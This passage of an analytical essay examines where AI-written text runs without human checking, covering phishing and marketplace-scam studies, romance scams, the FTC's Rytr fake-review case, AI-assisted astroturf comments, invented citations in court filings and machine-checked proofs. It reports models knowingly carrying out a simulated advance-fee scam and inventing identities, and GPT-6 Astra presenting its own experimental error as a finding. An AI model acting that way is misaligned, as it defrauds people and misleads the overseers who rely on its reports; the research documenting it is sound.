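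Two studies from 2026 measured people's impressions rather than clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing samples, especially when the emails were well personalised. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people said what they would do with messages they knew were simulated phishing. Neither study changes the 2024 estimate of how much a human check adds.

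Models can also help detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the test included so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would be too high for a practical filter.

### Models that answer the replies

Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested in *I Do Intend to Deliver* whether current models will do the more expensive part of a scam. In the scam, which is common on marketplace sites, a seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 simulated conversations, with the same model playing the buyer.

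The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 percent. Running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. The ten cents in the example above is therefore more than enough for a short exchange, though a scam that takes weeks would cost more. The buyers were models, so the 61 percent is weak evidence of how often people would pay.

The study is better evidence about the sellers. Eight of the ten models went along with the scam in almost every conversation, while Grok 4.7 refused all 120. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which removed the fraud without a refusal. In 133 conversations, the seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway.

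Buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity paid in only 21 percent of the conversations in which the model cooperated, compared with 87 to 92 percent for the other types of buyer. Some models got around this by inventing an identity, which would be an error in most uses of language models but here served the operator's purpose.

### Romance scams

Longer scams give a model more chances to make mistakes. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using people they have trafficked.

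For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 scam insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, and five victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of staff contacted strangers and built trust with them, largely by following scripts. They dropped people who had little money, rarely answered or kept expressing doubts. This is the screening that Herley described, except that the workers did it during the conversation.

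All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies. But workers copied the text in and out by hand, so a person still handled each reply. No insider reported a model building trust entirely by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The compounds therefore kept people in the conversation to save money rather than out of concern about the model's errors. Falling prices may since have removed that obstacle.

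Gressel and colleagues also compared a model with people. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an agent that wrote and sent its own messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it for the agent and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

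The agent sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but people readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. It could explain away a mistake within seconds in a private chat, whereas CopyCop's leaked prompts stayed on the page for investigators to find.

The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it is, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not the months of practice that real scammers have. The two partners also recommended different apps. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial does not show whether an agent could hold a stranger's interest after a first message.

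Gressel and colleagues ran three existing filters on 250 generated romance-baiting dialogues, and none correctly identified any of them, although Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 percent of dialogues about fake tax demands. Early messages in a romance scam are just friendly conversation. The researchers recommend looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments.

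Senior staff take over when it is time to collect the money. Insiders consistently said that this stage was too important to automate, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Applying the review rule from the first section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a victim is about to transfer $50,000, and a model would lose the payment through a mistake one time in twenty. Using the model would cost the group $2,500 on average, far more than a few hours of a specialist's time.

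### How far automation has gone

Meta's August 2026 report found that scammers use AI at every stage of their operations but have not automated the whole process. The remaining bottlenecks mostly involve money. Scammers need convincing businesses or accounts that can receive payments, and they have to move the money without losing the victim's trust and then launder it. Opening large numbers of online accounts is also difficult because platforms have long experience detecting scripts.

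Meta can see little of what happens after a victim leaves its platforms, and it has a financial interest in the subject. Fortune (2025) reports a Reuters finding that Meta readmitted 4,000 suspended Chinese advertising agencies in late 2024. The agencies brought in $240 million a year, about half of it linked to ads that broke Meta's rules. But the insiders from the compounds independently described the same division of labour, with people in charge of the payments.

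Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated religious, political and celebrity images. The operators told people who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay a fee to receive it. Readers often took the images for ordinary junk and did not report them, so the images' poor quality may have helped the network survive.

The other network consisted of about 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably for other scammers to use later. Software had apparently generated the accounts' Hindi names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of consonants. The names helped Meta find the accounts before scammers used them to contact anyone. A Hindi speaker could have spotted the problem within minutes by checking a small sample. The operators had treated the names as unimportant, but a repeated error in them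 put all the accounts at risk.

Official loss figures are weaker evidence about automation. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, in just over a million complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI counted AI-related cases separately for the first time, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts them at about 22,000 complaints (2 percent of the total) and $893 million in losses (4 percent). Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

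The FBI thinks these figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell that a model wrote to them. The totals also don't separate scams that a model ran from scams in which a person used a generated photograph. The Consumer Federation of America puts true losses at an estimated $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate adds no separate evidence about AI's share.

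### Wasting scammers' time

Herley pointed out that defenders could exploit false positives by adding fake victims. When real victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer can profitably find by a factor of a thousand or more. In the example above, 1,000 fake replies would cost a scammer who answers by hand $20,000, more than the absurd email's $8,000 profit, while a scammer using a model to answer would lose only $100.

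*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies agents that pose as victims to collect information about scammers, and describes an arms race in which scammers use their own agents to screen out these fake victims. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes raising the cost of each conversation by making scammers' models use more tokens. In the example, that cost would have to rise two-hundredfold to match a human worker's. A fake victim may do more damage by keeping the conversation going until a senior scammer takes over, because that person's time is still expensive and the conversation might reveal where the money is supposed to go.

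## Product reviews and public comments in bulk

A product review or a letter to a regulator can have an effect even if nobody reads it closely, because people often look only at the totals. A shopper may compare two products by their star ratings, and an official may remember only that a proposal drew thousands of objections. Each text adds to a count, so it only has to pass as the work of a real customer or resident, whereas a scam works only if somebody reads the message and believes it.

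A product's average rating is easy to change when it has few reviews. If a product has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, 40 fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.5. At the 0.1 cents per short text estimated earlier, writing all 40 would cost four cents, not counting the accounts needed to post them.

Editing can make a fake review more plausible but not true, because no customer had the experience it describes. An honest customer who drafts a review with a model can correct whatever the model got wrong. A legal dispute over one writing tool, Rytr, was largely about whether its users were honest customers correcting their drafts.

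### The case against Rytr

Rytr offers templates for more than 40 kinds of text, such as emails and blog posts. In April 2021 it added one for reviews. The user chose a language and a tone and typed in a few keywords. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

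Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had generated over 10,000 reviews each. One generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. Unlimited output cost $29 a month, so the December reviews cost about 0.07 cents each. Reading each one for a minute would have taken about 650 of the month's 744 hours, so the subscriber can't have read most of them carefully. The subscriber may not have posted most of them, because Rytr's users had to copy each text by hand.

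In September 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case. The commission accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also charged that the tool was unfair, which in US law means that it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The majority argued that the tool had almost no legitimate use, because it invented details that would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supported the case and said the product was easy for bad actors to exploit.

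Rytr settled. The FTC's final order, approved that December, barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews and required twenty years of compliance reports, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*.

The two dissenting commissioners objected to blaming the maker of a tool for what its users might do with it. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that people can also use pencils and printers to deceive. He cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision that makers of video recorders did not break copyright law, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Ferguson would have held a supplier responsible if its product had no reasonable use except deception, or if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to deceive. He saw no evidence that either condition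 was met, and the FTC had not identified any published review generated by Rytr.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews that users posted without scrutiny. She asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it expected that. She thought even an invented detail could help an honest customer. The line about shedding, for instance, might remind a dog owner that the shedding had got worse, and the owner could then correct the draft.

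Holyoak's account fits a customer who writes a few reviews, but not the subscriber who generated hundreds for particular garage door companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Paramus. Still, the FTC's case had a serious gap because it lacked any published example, and a fake review harms nobody until someone posts it.

Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely repeats the dissenters' reasoning. It adds that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan. The new majority also wrote that the complaint had acknowledged a legitimate use of the tool, producing first drafts that users could edit. However, the paragraph they cited mentions only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort.

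Their point about knowledge was stronger. The complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were posting fake reviews. The company's records contained 39,200 reviews of imitation luxury goods, so the FTC might have been able to argue that Rytr should have known. A narrower case based on that argument could have met Ferguson's test.

### The rule against fake reviews

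In August 2024, FTC commissioners voted 5–0 for a rule that prohibits fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and it took effect in October (Truth in Advertising, *The Growing AI Conundrum*). In December 2025 the FTC warned companies about possible violations (Mondaq). The law firm Fox Rothschild interprets the warning and the Rytr decision as a shift in attention from tools that could produce fake reviews to the people who publish them (*FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

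There is a good argument for that shift. Any general chatbot can write a review of dog shampoo, so banning Rytr's template would probably have prevented few fake reviews. A penalty for posting fake reviews also falls on the business that decides what to post. But the FTC has to find that business first, while Rytr had the records of all its heaviest users in one place. If a business earns $5,000 from fake reviews and has a one in a hundred chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to make the reviews unprofitable.

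Rytr's records count drafts, so they don't show how many published reviews came from a model. Researchers can run detectors on published reviews, but even a small false-alarm rate matters when generated text is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of reviews are generated, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. About a fifth of the reviews it flags would then be human-written. The detector also can't tell whether a generated review came from an invented customer or a real one who wanted help with the wording, so it can't measure how many reviews are fake.

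### Letters to state legislators

Bulk comments to government are older than language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which limited how internet providers could treat different traffic. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than eight million, and a college student who supported the rules used a script to submit seven million. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, so the manipulation was easy to spot.

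The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner give these figures in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they ran a field experiment to test whether a model could remove the clue by writing a different letter each time. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new letters based on theirs. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators. They counted replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a clearly robotic or nonsensical message.

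Overall, the reply rate for GPT-3's letters was about two percentage points lower than for the students' letters. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did about four points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A two-point difference means a sender loses one reply for every 50 letters written by a model instead of a person. Someone with a large mailing list could easily accept that loss. But the experiment does not show that the letters changed any votes, and a reply may be a standard one from an assistant. Each legislator also got only four or five emails, so the experiment tested whether single letters pass as genuine, not how an office reacts to thousands at once.

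Some of GPT-3's errors did attract attention. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner argued that avoiding such slips requires a person to read the letters, which defeats the purpose of automating them. But this would discourage a sender only if the slips did much harm. A suspicious legislator can ignore one letter and still count the others, unless the slip leads the office to look for an organized campaign. Such slips are probably much rarer with current models.

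### The CiviClick comments

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 to reject rules meant to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid fees on gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

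The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

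Agency staff had noticed odd details. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one.

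Five replies are too few to estimate the share of senders who knew nothing. Even if the replies were a random sample, that share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to answer. The agency reached no conclusion about the whole batch.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message, which is plausible for an organised campaign. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of that denial. The company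 also denied sending emails without people's consent.

The headline on the reprinted article therefore goes beyond what anyone has established. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. A fault in an ordinary mailing template could also explain the email that thanked the wrong person. The evidence about consent is stronger and concerns at least three people.

The effect of the emails is also uncertain. People inside the agency said the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink, a consultant with an obvious interest in saying so, said in a sponsored article that they "made a massive difference". Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a US attorney had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, but two votes would still have reversed the result.

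The suspicious emails seem to have done the campaign little harm. The newspaper published its investigation in February 2026, eight months after the vote. In March, 22 California officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An investigation could still hurt those involved, but the board had already made its decision. An error discovered after the vote does much less harm to a campaign that needs its texts to pass as genuine only until then.

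### Separating real senders from invented ones

If comments like these are fake, most of the harm falls on people other than the senders. The agency had estimated that its rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths, and residents who wrote honest letters for or against the rules now face doubts about all the letters. If an official believes that nine in ten letters are fake and can't tell which, a real letter counts for a tenth of what it did. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told a hearing that small local governments may have 48 hours to find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments (KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026)). Reading them all in that time, at a minute per comment, would take more than ten people working around the clock.

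Requiring proof of identity would help, but it also deters people. Online comments have made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part, and some of them may not want to hand over personal data. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes milder options, such as asking for a postcode, but a campaign with a good mailing list could easily supply postcodes. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. About 250 people joined the Southern California board's meeting online or in person, and faking that many speakers would be much harder than faking that many emails.

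Many people who use a model to write to the government mean what they send. In Britain, two Kent residents who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application built a service called Objector, which looks for grounds for objection and drafts the letter. Hundreds of such letters may burden a council, and some may contain false claims about planning law. But each one can represent a real neighbour's opinion, unlike a handwritten letter signed with a stranger's name.

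California passed two laws in 2026 that address the problem. One bars employers of lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support, or from writing to state officials in someone's name without permission (California State Assembly (2026)). It applies whether or not the employer used AI to write the text. The other, Cabaldon's bill SB 1159, became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the version that legislators considered in June, AI systems and robots would not count as "persons" with a right to comment or request records.

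Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill would hinder participation and do little about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They had a point, because a fabricated comment carries a person's name, and the agency still has to find out whether that person sent it. The June version of the bill let agencies use the detection tools that another state law requires AI companies to provide. The committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they would not help with an email. Even a reliable text detector would flag an Objector user's letter and miss a handwritten forgery. The committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI to help them comment and to make it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part.

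## Were these the first uses to run without human checks?

Propagandists, scammers and content farms have published a great deal of model-written text that nobody read first. But lawyers have also filed such text in court without reading it, and companies let chatbots answer customers unsupervised. Whether the error-tolerant uses came first depends on when, and how completely, people stopped checking each one.

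### OpenAI's early rules

OpenAI at first limited what developers could build with GPT-3. *Autoregressive Propaganda*, a blog post from that period, reproduces part of OpenAI's list of forbidden applications. Developers could not build software that posted on social media "automatically or in a largely-automated fashion", or tools for influencing political opinions. Only trusted customers could mass-produce articles for search engines, and only for themselves. In a forum thread, *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one developer took the terms to forbid even text that users would paste into social media by hand. OpenAI also told people, in its *Sharing & publication policy*, to "manually review each generation" before sharing it.

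OpenAI evidently expected people to try to automate propaganda and bulk marketing. But the same list also barred automated news writing, medically or economically sensitive content and "unconstrained chatbots", so the list was a precaution against unchecked text in general. The rules may also have delayed the uses they listed. OpenAI relaxed them during 2022, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. It simplified the rules on article writing in January, and stopped requiring developers to wait for approval in October and to register their applications on 9 November.

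Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot that would discuss almost any subject. Nobody at OpenAI read the answers before users did, so ChatGPT produced unchecked output on a far larger scale than any known propaganda campaign. People ask chatbots about medicine and investments, where a wrong answer can do harm, though mostly to the person who asked. ChatGPT therefore fits the argument about losses from errors, which concerns only the publisher's losses, but not the narrower prediction that propaganda and marketing would be the first uses to run unchecked. Machine translation, one of the useful tasks on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, doesn't fit that prediction either, because people were reading unchecked translations on the web years before ChatGPT.

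### Where AI writing spread

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates the share of text that people wrote with AI in four large collections between January 2022 and September 2024. The method estimates the share for a whole collection and doesn't label individual texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the study as a chapter.

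| Collection | Number of texts | AI-assisted share by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | up to 24% |
| Consumer complaints about financial companies | 687,241 | about 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | nearly 14% |
| Job adverts | 304.3 million | just under 10% (small firms) |

AI-assisted text was most common in press releases, the closest of the four to marketing, but the rest of the order doesn't follow how much harm errors do. Someone who complains about a bank usually wants money back, and a wrong date or amount can weaken the case. AI-assisted text was more common in the UN's releases than in job adverts, although a mistake in a UN statement can cause a diplomatic row and a clumsy job advert does little damage.

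These figures measure adoption, not whether people checked the output. A company may have a lawyer and two managers approve a press release that a model drafted. Adoption seemed to level off in 2024, but Liang and colleagues could not tell whether it had stopped rising or newer models had become harder to detect.

Anthropic's data on its Claude models are more recent and offer limited evidence about supervision. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. People left the most to Claude when they were making things such as apps, websites, games and presentations, and the least when they wanted calculations, translations or answers to simple questions.

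The index also shows that supervision of the same use can differ between products. In the ordinary chat product and Cowork, a similar product for longer tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. The user may still have read and edited the post, but with only one prompt, any check came after the whole text was finished.

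People were more involved in tasks from better-paid occupations, where conversations had about one and a half times as many turns as in the worst-paid third. This may be because people supervise more when errors are more serious, or just because the tasks are longer.

Anthropic found in its January 2026 index that the most common tasks were mostly related to coding, and that automated use made up most of the traffic from customers' own software. This suggests that programming was at least as likely as marketing to lose close supervision early. However, many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, and the company cannot observe propagandists who run open-weight models.

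### How much output people read

Few studies have measured human checking directly. One is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own staff (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The share of work spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

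People were still part of the process, since agents often had to stop for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. A human check is therefore a greater burden than the review rule suggests, because it leaves agents idle as well as taking the reader's time. A company with faster agents thus has a reason to drop checks even if its errors are no less harmful than before.

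The half-week figure estimates how long full reading would take, not how much employees actually read. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it builds the agents itself and its staff use them far more than most people do.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings are a good test of the claim because whoever files one is easy to identify and a judge may punish mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

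The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, and he mostly credits better models. The fall may partly reflect the delay before cases reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026. If the figures all count the same thing, late additions have increased the pre-2026 total by about a third. A similar increase in the third-quarter figure would cancel the decline.

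The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 US entries that the database held on 12 October. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them. Courts imposed professional sanctions in 116 of those 587 and ordered payments, which include fines and the other side's legal fees, in 158. The median payment was $3,000. Some courts go further. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay costs of up to $10,000 after three faulty filings.

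Under the review rule, whether a check is worthwhile depends on the kind of check. Looking up a brief's citations is much cheaper than reading the whole brief closely. The Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing a draft with real court records, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Suppose an assistant paid $40 an hour looks up every citation in 15 minutes, at a cost of $10, and catches 90 percent of the invented ones. If one draft in ten contains an invented case, the check saves money when such a case costs the lawyer more than about $111 on average. Even if only one in twenty invented cases leads to a $3,000 payment, the average loss is $150, which is above that threshold before counting damage to the lawyer's reputation.

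These lawyers therefore skipped a check that was in their own interest. But checking becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If only one draft in a hundred contains an invented case, the threshold rises to about $1,111, and the risk of a $3,000 payment would have to exceed one in three to justify the check on its own. A lawyer would then need other reasons to check, such as the risk of losing the motion, the client or the right to practise.

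### People who represent themselves

Most of the US entries (885) involve people without a lawyer, whom courts treat more gently than lawyers. In a run of entries from late April and early May 2026, Charlotin recorded payments or proposed payments of $1,000 to $17,200 in 9 of the 18 cases involving lawyers, and none in the 28 cases involving people who represented themselves. Most of those people received a warning or an order to explain the error.

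Checking is also harder for these people, since many of them don't know how to look up a case or judge whether it is relevant. For a litigant with little money and a low chance of winning, an unread filing can be close to an error-tolerant use. But in one of those 28 cases, an Iowa appeals court treated some of the litigant's arguments as abandoned because they lacked valid support.

Much of the burden falls on others. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The opponent has to look for a case that doesn't exist, which usually takes longer than finding a real one.

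The people who are supposed to catch such errors have also made them. In the same run of entries, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities, and invented citations appeared in the work of both a prosecutor and a judge in a Georgia case. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed use of AI or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up, although almost any citation check would have been worth paying for in a case of that size.

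### Why people skip checks that would pay

Misplaced trust explains some of these cases. Lawyers have blamed products made for their profession, including tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw, which look more reliable than a general chatbot because they retrieve real documents. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that such systems still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Some people may not realise they are relying on a language model. A senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

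Time pressure probably contributes too, as it did at the Chicago Sun-Times, but the database doesn't record how busy anyone was. It is easier to see how the harm falls on other people. A junior lawyer saves an hour immediately and may never be penalized, but if a penalty does come, the client, the supervising partner and the court share the damage. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses, so evidently some lawyers know the rule and still don't follow it.

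The review rule therefore describes what a well-informed publisher would do, but real publishers can check too little or too much. CNET's editors reviewed generated articles and missed obvious mistakes. A propagandist may keep paying for unnecessary review out of habit.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 decision mentioned earlier, a chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy page contradicted this. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

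The chatbot was probably an older kind of program than a language model, because the conversation took place in November 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Even so, people often cite the case as a warning about language models.

The decision also doesn't show that someone should have approved every reply. If reading one reply costs 30 cents and catches 90 percent of errors, the check saves money only if more than about one reply in 2,400 would otherwise lead to a loss of C$812. The true rate is probably much lower, because most customers who get a wrong answer never sue. Testing the chatbot's answers about refunds against the airline's policy before customers used it would have been a better check, and would have cost the same however many conversations followed.

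### Machine checks in place of people

One false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The proof has to be written in a formal language, which is laborious for people, but agents can now do much of that work.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The following month Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The published proof of that result runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take a person about 2,500 hours to read at ten minutes a page. Axiom's agents produced the computer-checked version in 24 days, according to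 the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*.

The project also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians had relied for decades on human checks that missed these errors, so replacing people with a machine made the checking stricter.

A proof checker also makes less reliable models useful. Suppose one attempt at a step costs 10 cents and only one in a hundred succeeds. Each valid step then costs $10 on average, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. If a person had to review every attempt, a model with that success rate would be worthless for this work. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, but the statement is normally much shorter than the proof.

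Software can be checked more fully than ordinary prose but less fully than proofs. Tests can show that a program gives the right answer in the cases they cover, but not that they cover every case that matters. At Anthropic, engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people, according to the Korean summary of the employment study. This is encouraging, but the company did not choose at random which engineers used agents, and a low reversal rate could mean that people have stopped reading the code and so miss its mistakes, rather than that the code is good.

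### Work that is hard to check by machine

More open-ended work often has no test to run. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. It describes a score of 65 percent as "still a failed task", because someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

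In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The description of that finding could have been fluent and well organised, so a reviewer had to understand how the experiment worked to notice the problem, and a quick edit would not have revealed it.

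Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Using a model as the reviewer would be risky, because models that judge text tend to favour their own output.

Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The group now partly automates that step. Paying clients seem to have similar standards. The Remote Labor Index compares agents' work on real freelance projects with that of professionals. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent's output was good enough in 15.8 percent of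 projects, up from 2.5 percent when the test began. The projects include architecture and animation as well as text, so the figure is only a rough guide to writing.

### Comparing the uses

The table brings together the evidence on each use. The entries on error rates measure different things, so they can't rank the uses precisely.

| Use | How often output is flawed | Cost of an error to the publisher | Ease of machine checking | Human checking observed |
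|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from automated accounts | Unknown | Low, unless it exposes the network | Easy for leaked notes, hard for tone | None in IntelEye's campaign, by its co-founder's account |
| CopyCop's rewritten news | Traces of the model in 9% of French articles | Apparently low | Easy for leaked notes, hard for slant | Little or none |
| Phishing emails | 4% needed more than small changes of wording (2024) | Low, except with a valuable target | Hard | Unknown outside experiments |
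| Advertising text | Unknown | Low for slogans, high for prices and health claims | Easy for prices, hard for meaning | Mixed, with some changes running by default |
| Court filings | 17–33% for legal research tools (2025) | Median $3,000 where a US court ordered a lawyer to pay | Easy for whether a case exists, hard for arguments | Expected of lawyers, but some skip it |
| Customer-service chatbots | Unknown | About C$812 in Air Canada's case | Possible for standard questions | Usually none for each reply |
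| Software written by agents | Reversed about as often as human code at Anthropic | From trivial to very high | Good where tests exist | Partial |
| Formal proofs | Almost no invalid steps after checking | High | Nearly complete | One researcher directed the work on Fermat's theorem |
| Research tasks at Epoch AI | No model met the staff standard on any task | Often high | Hard | People review and correct the work |

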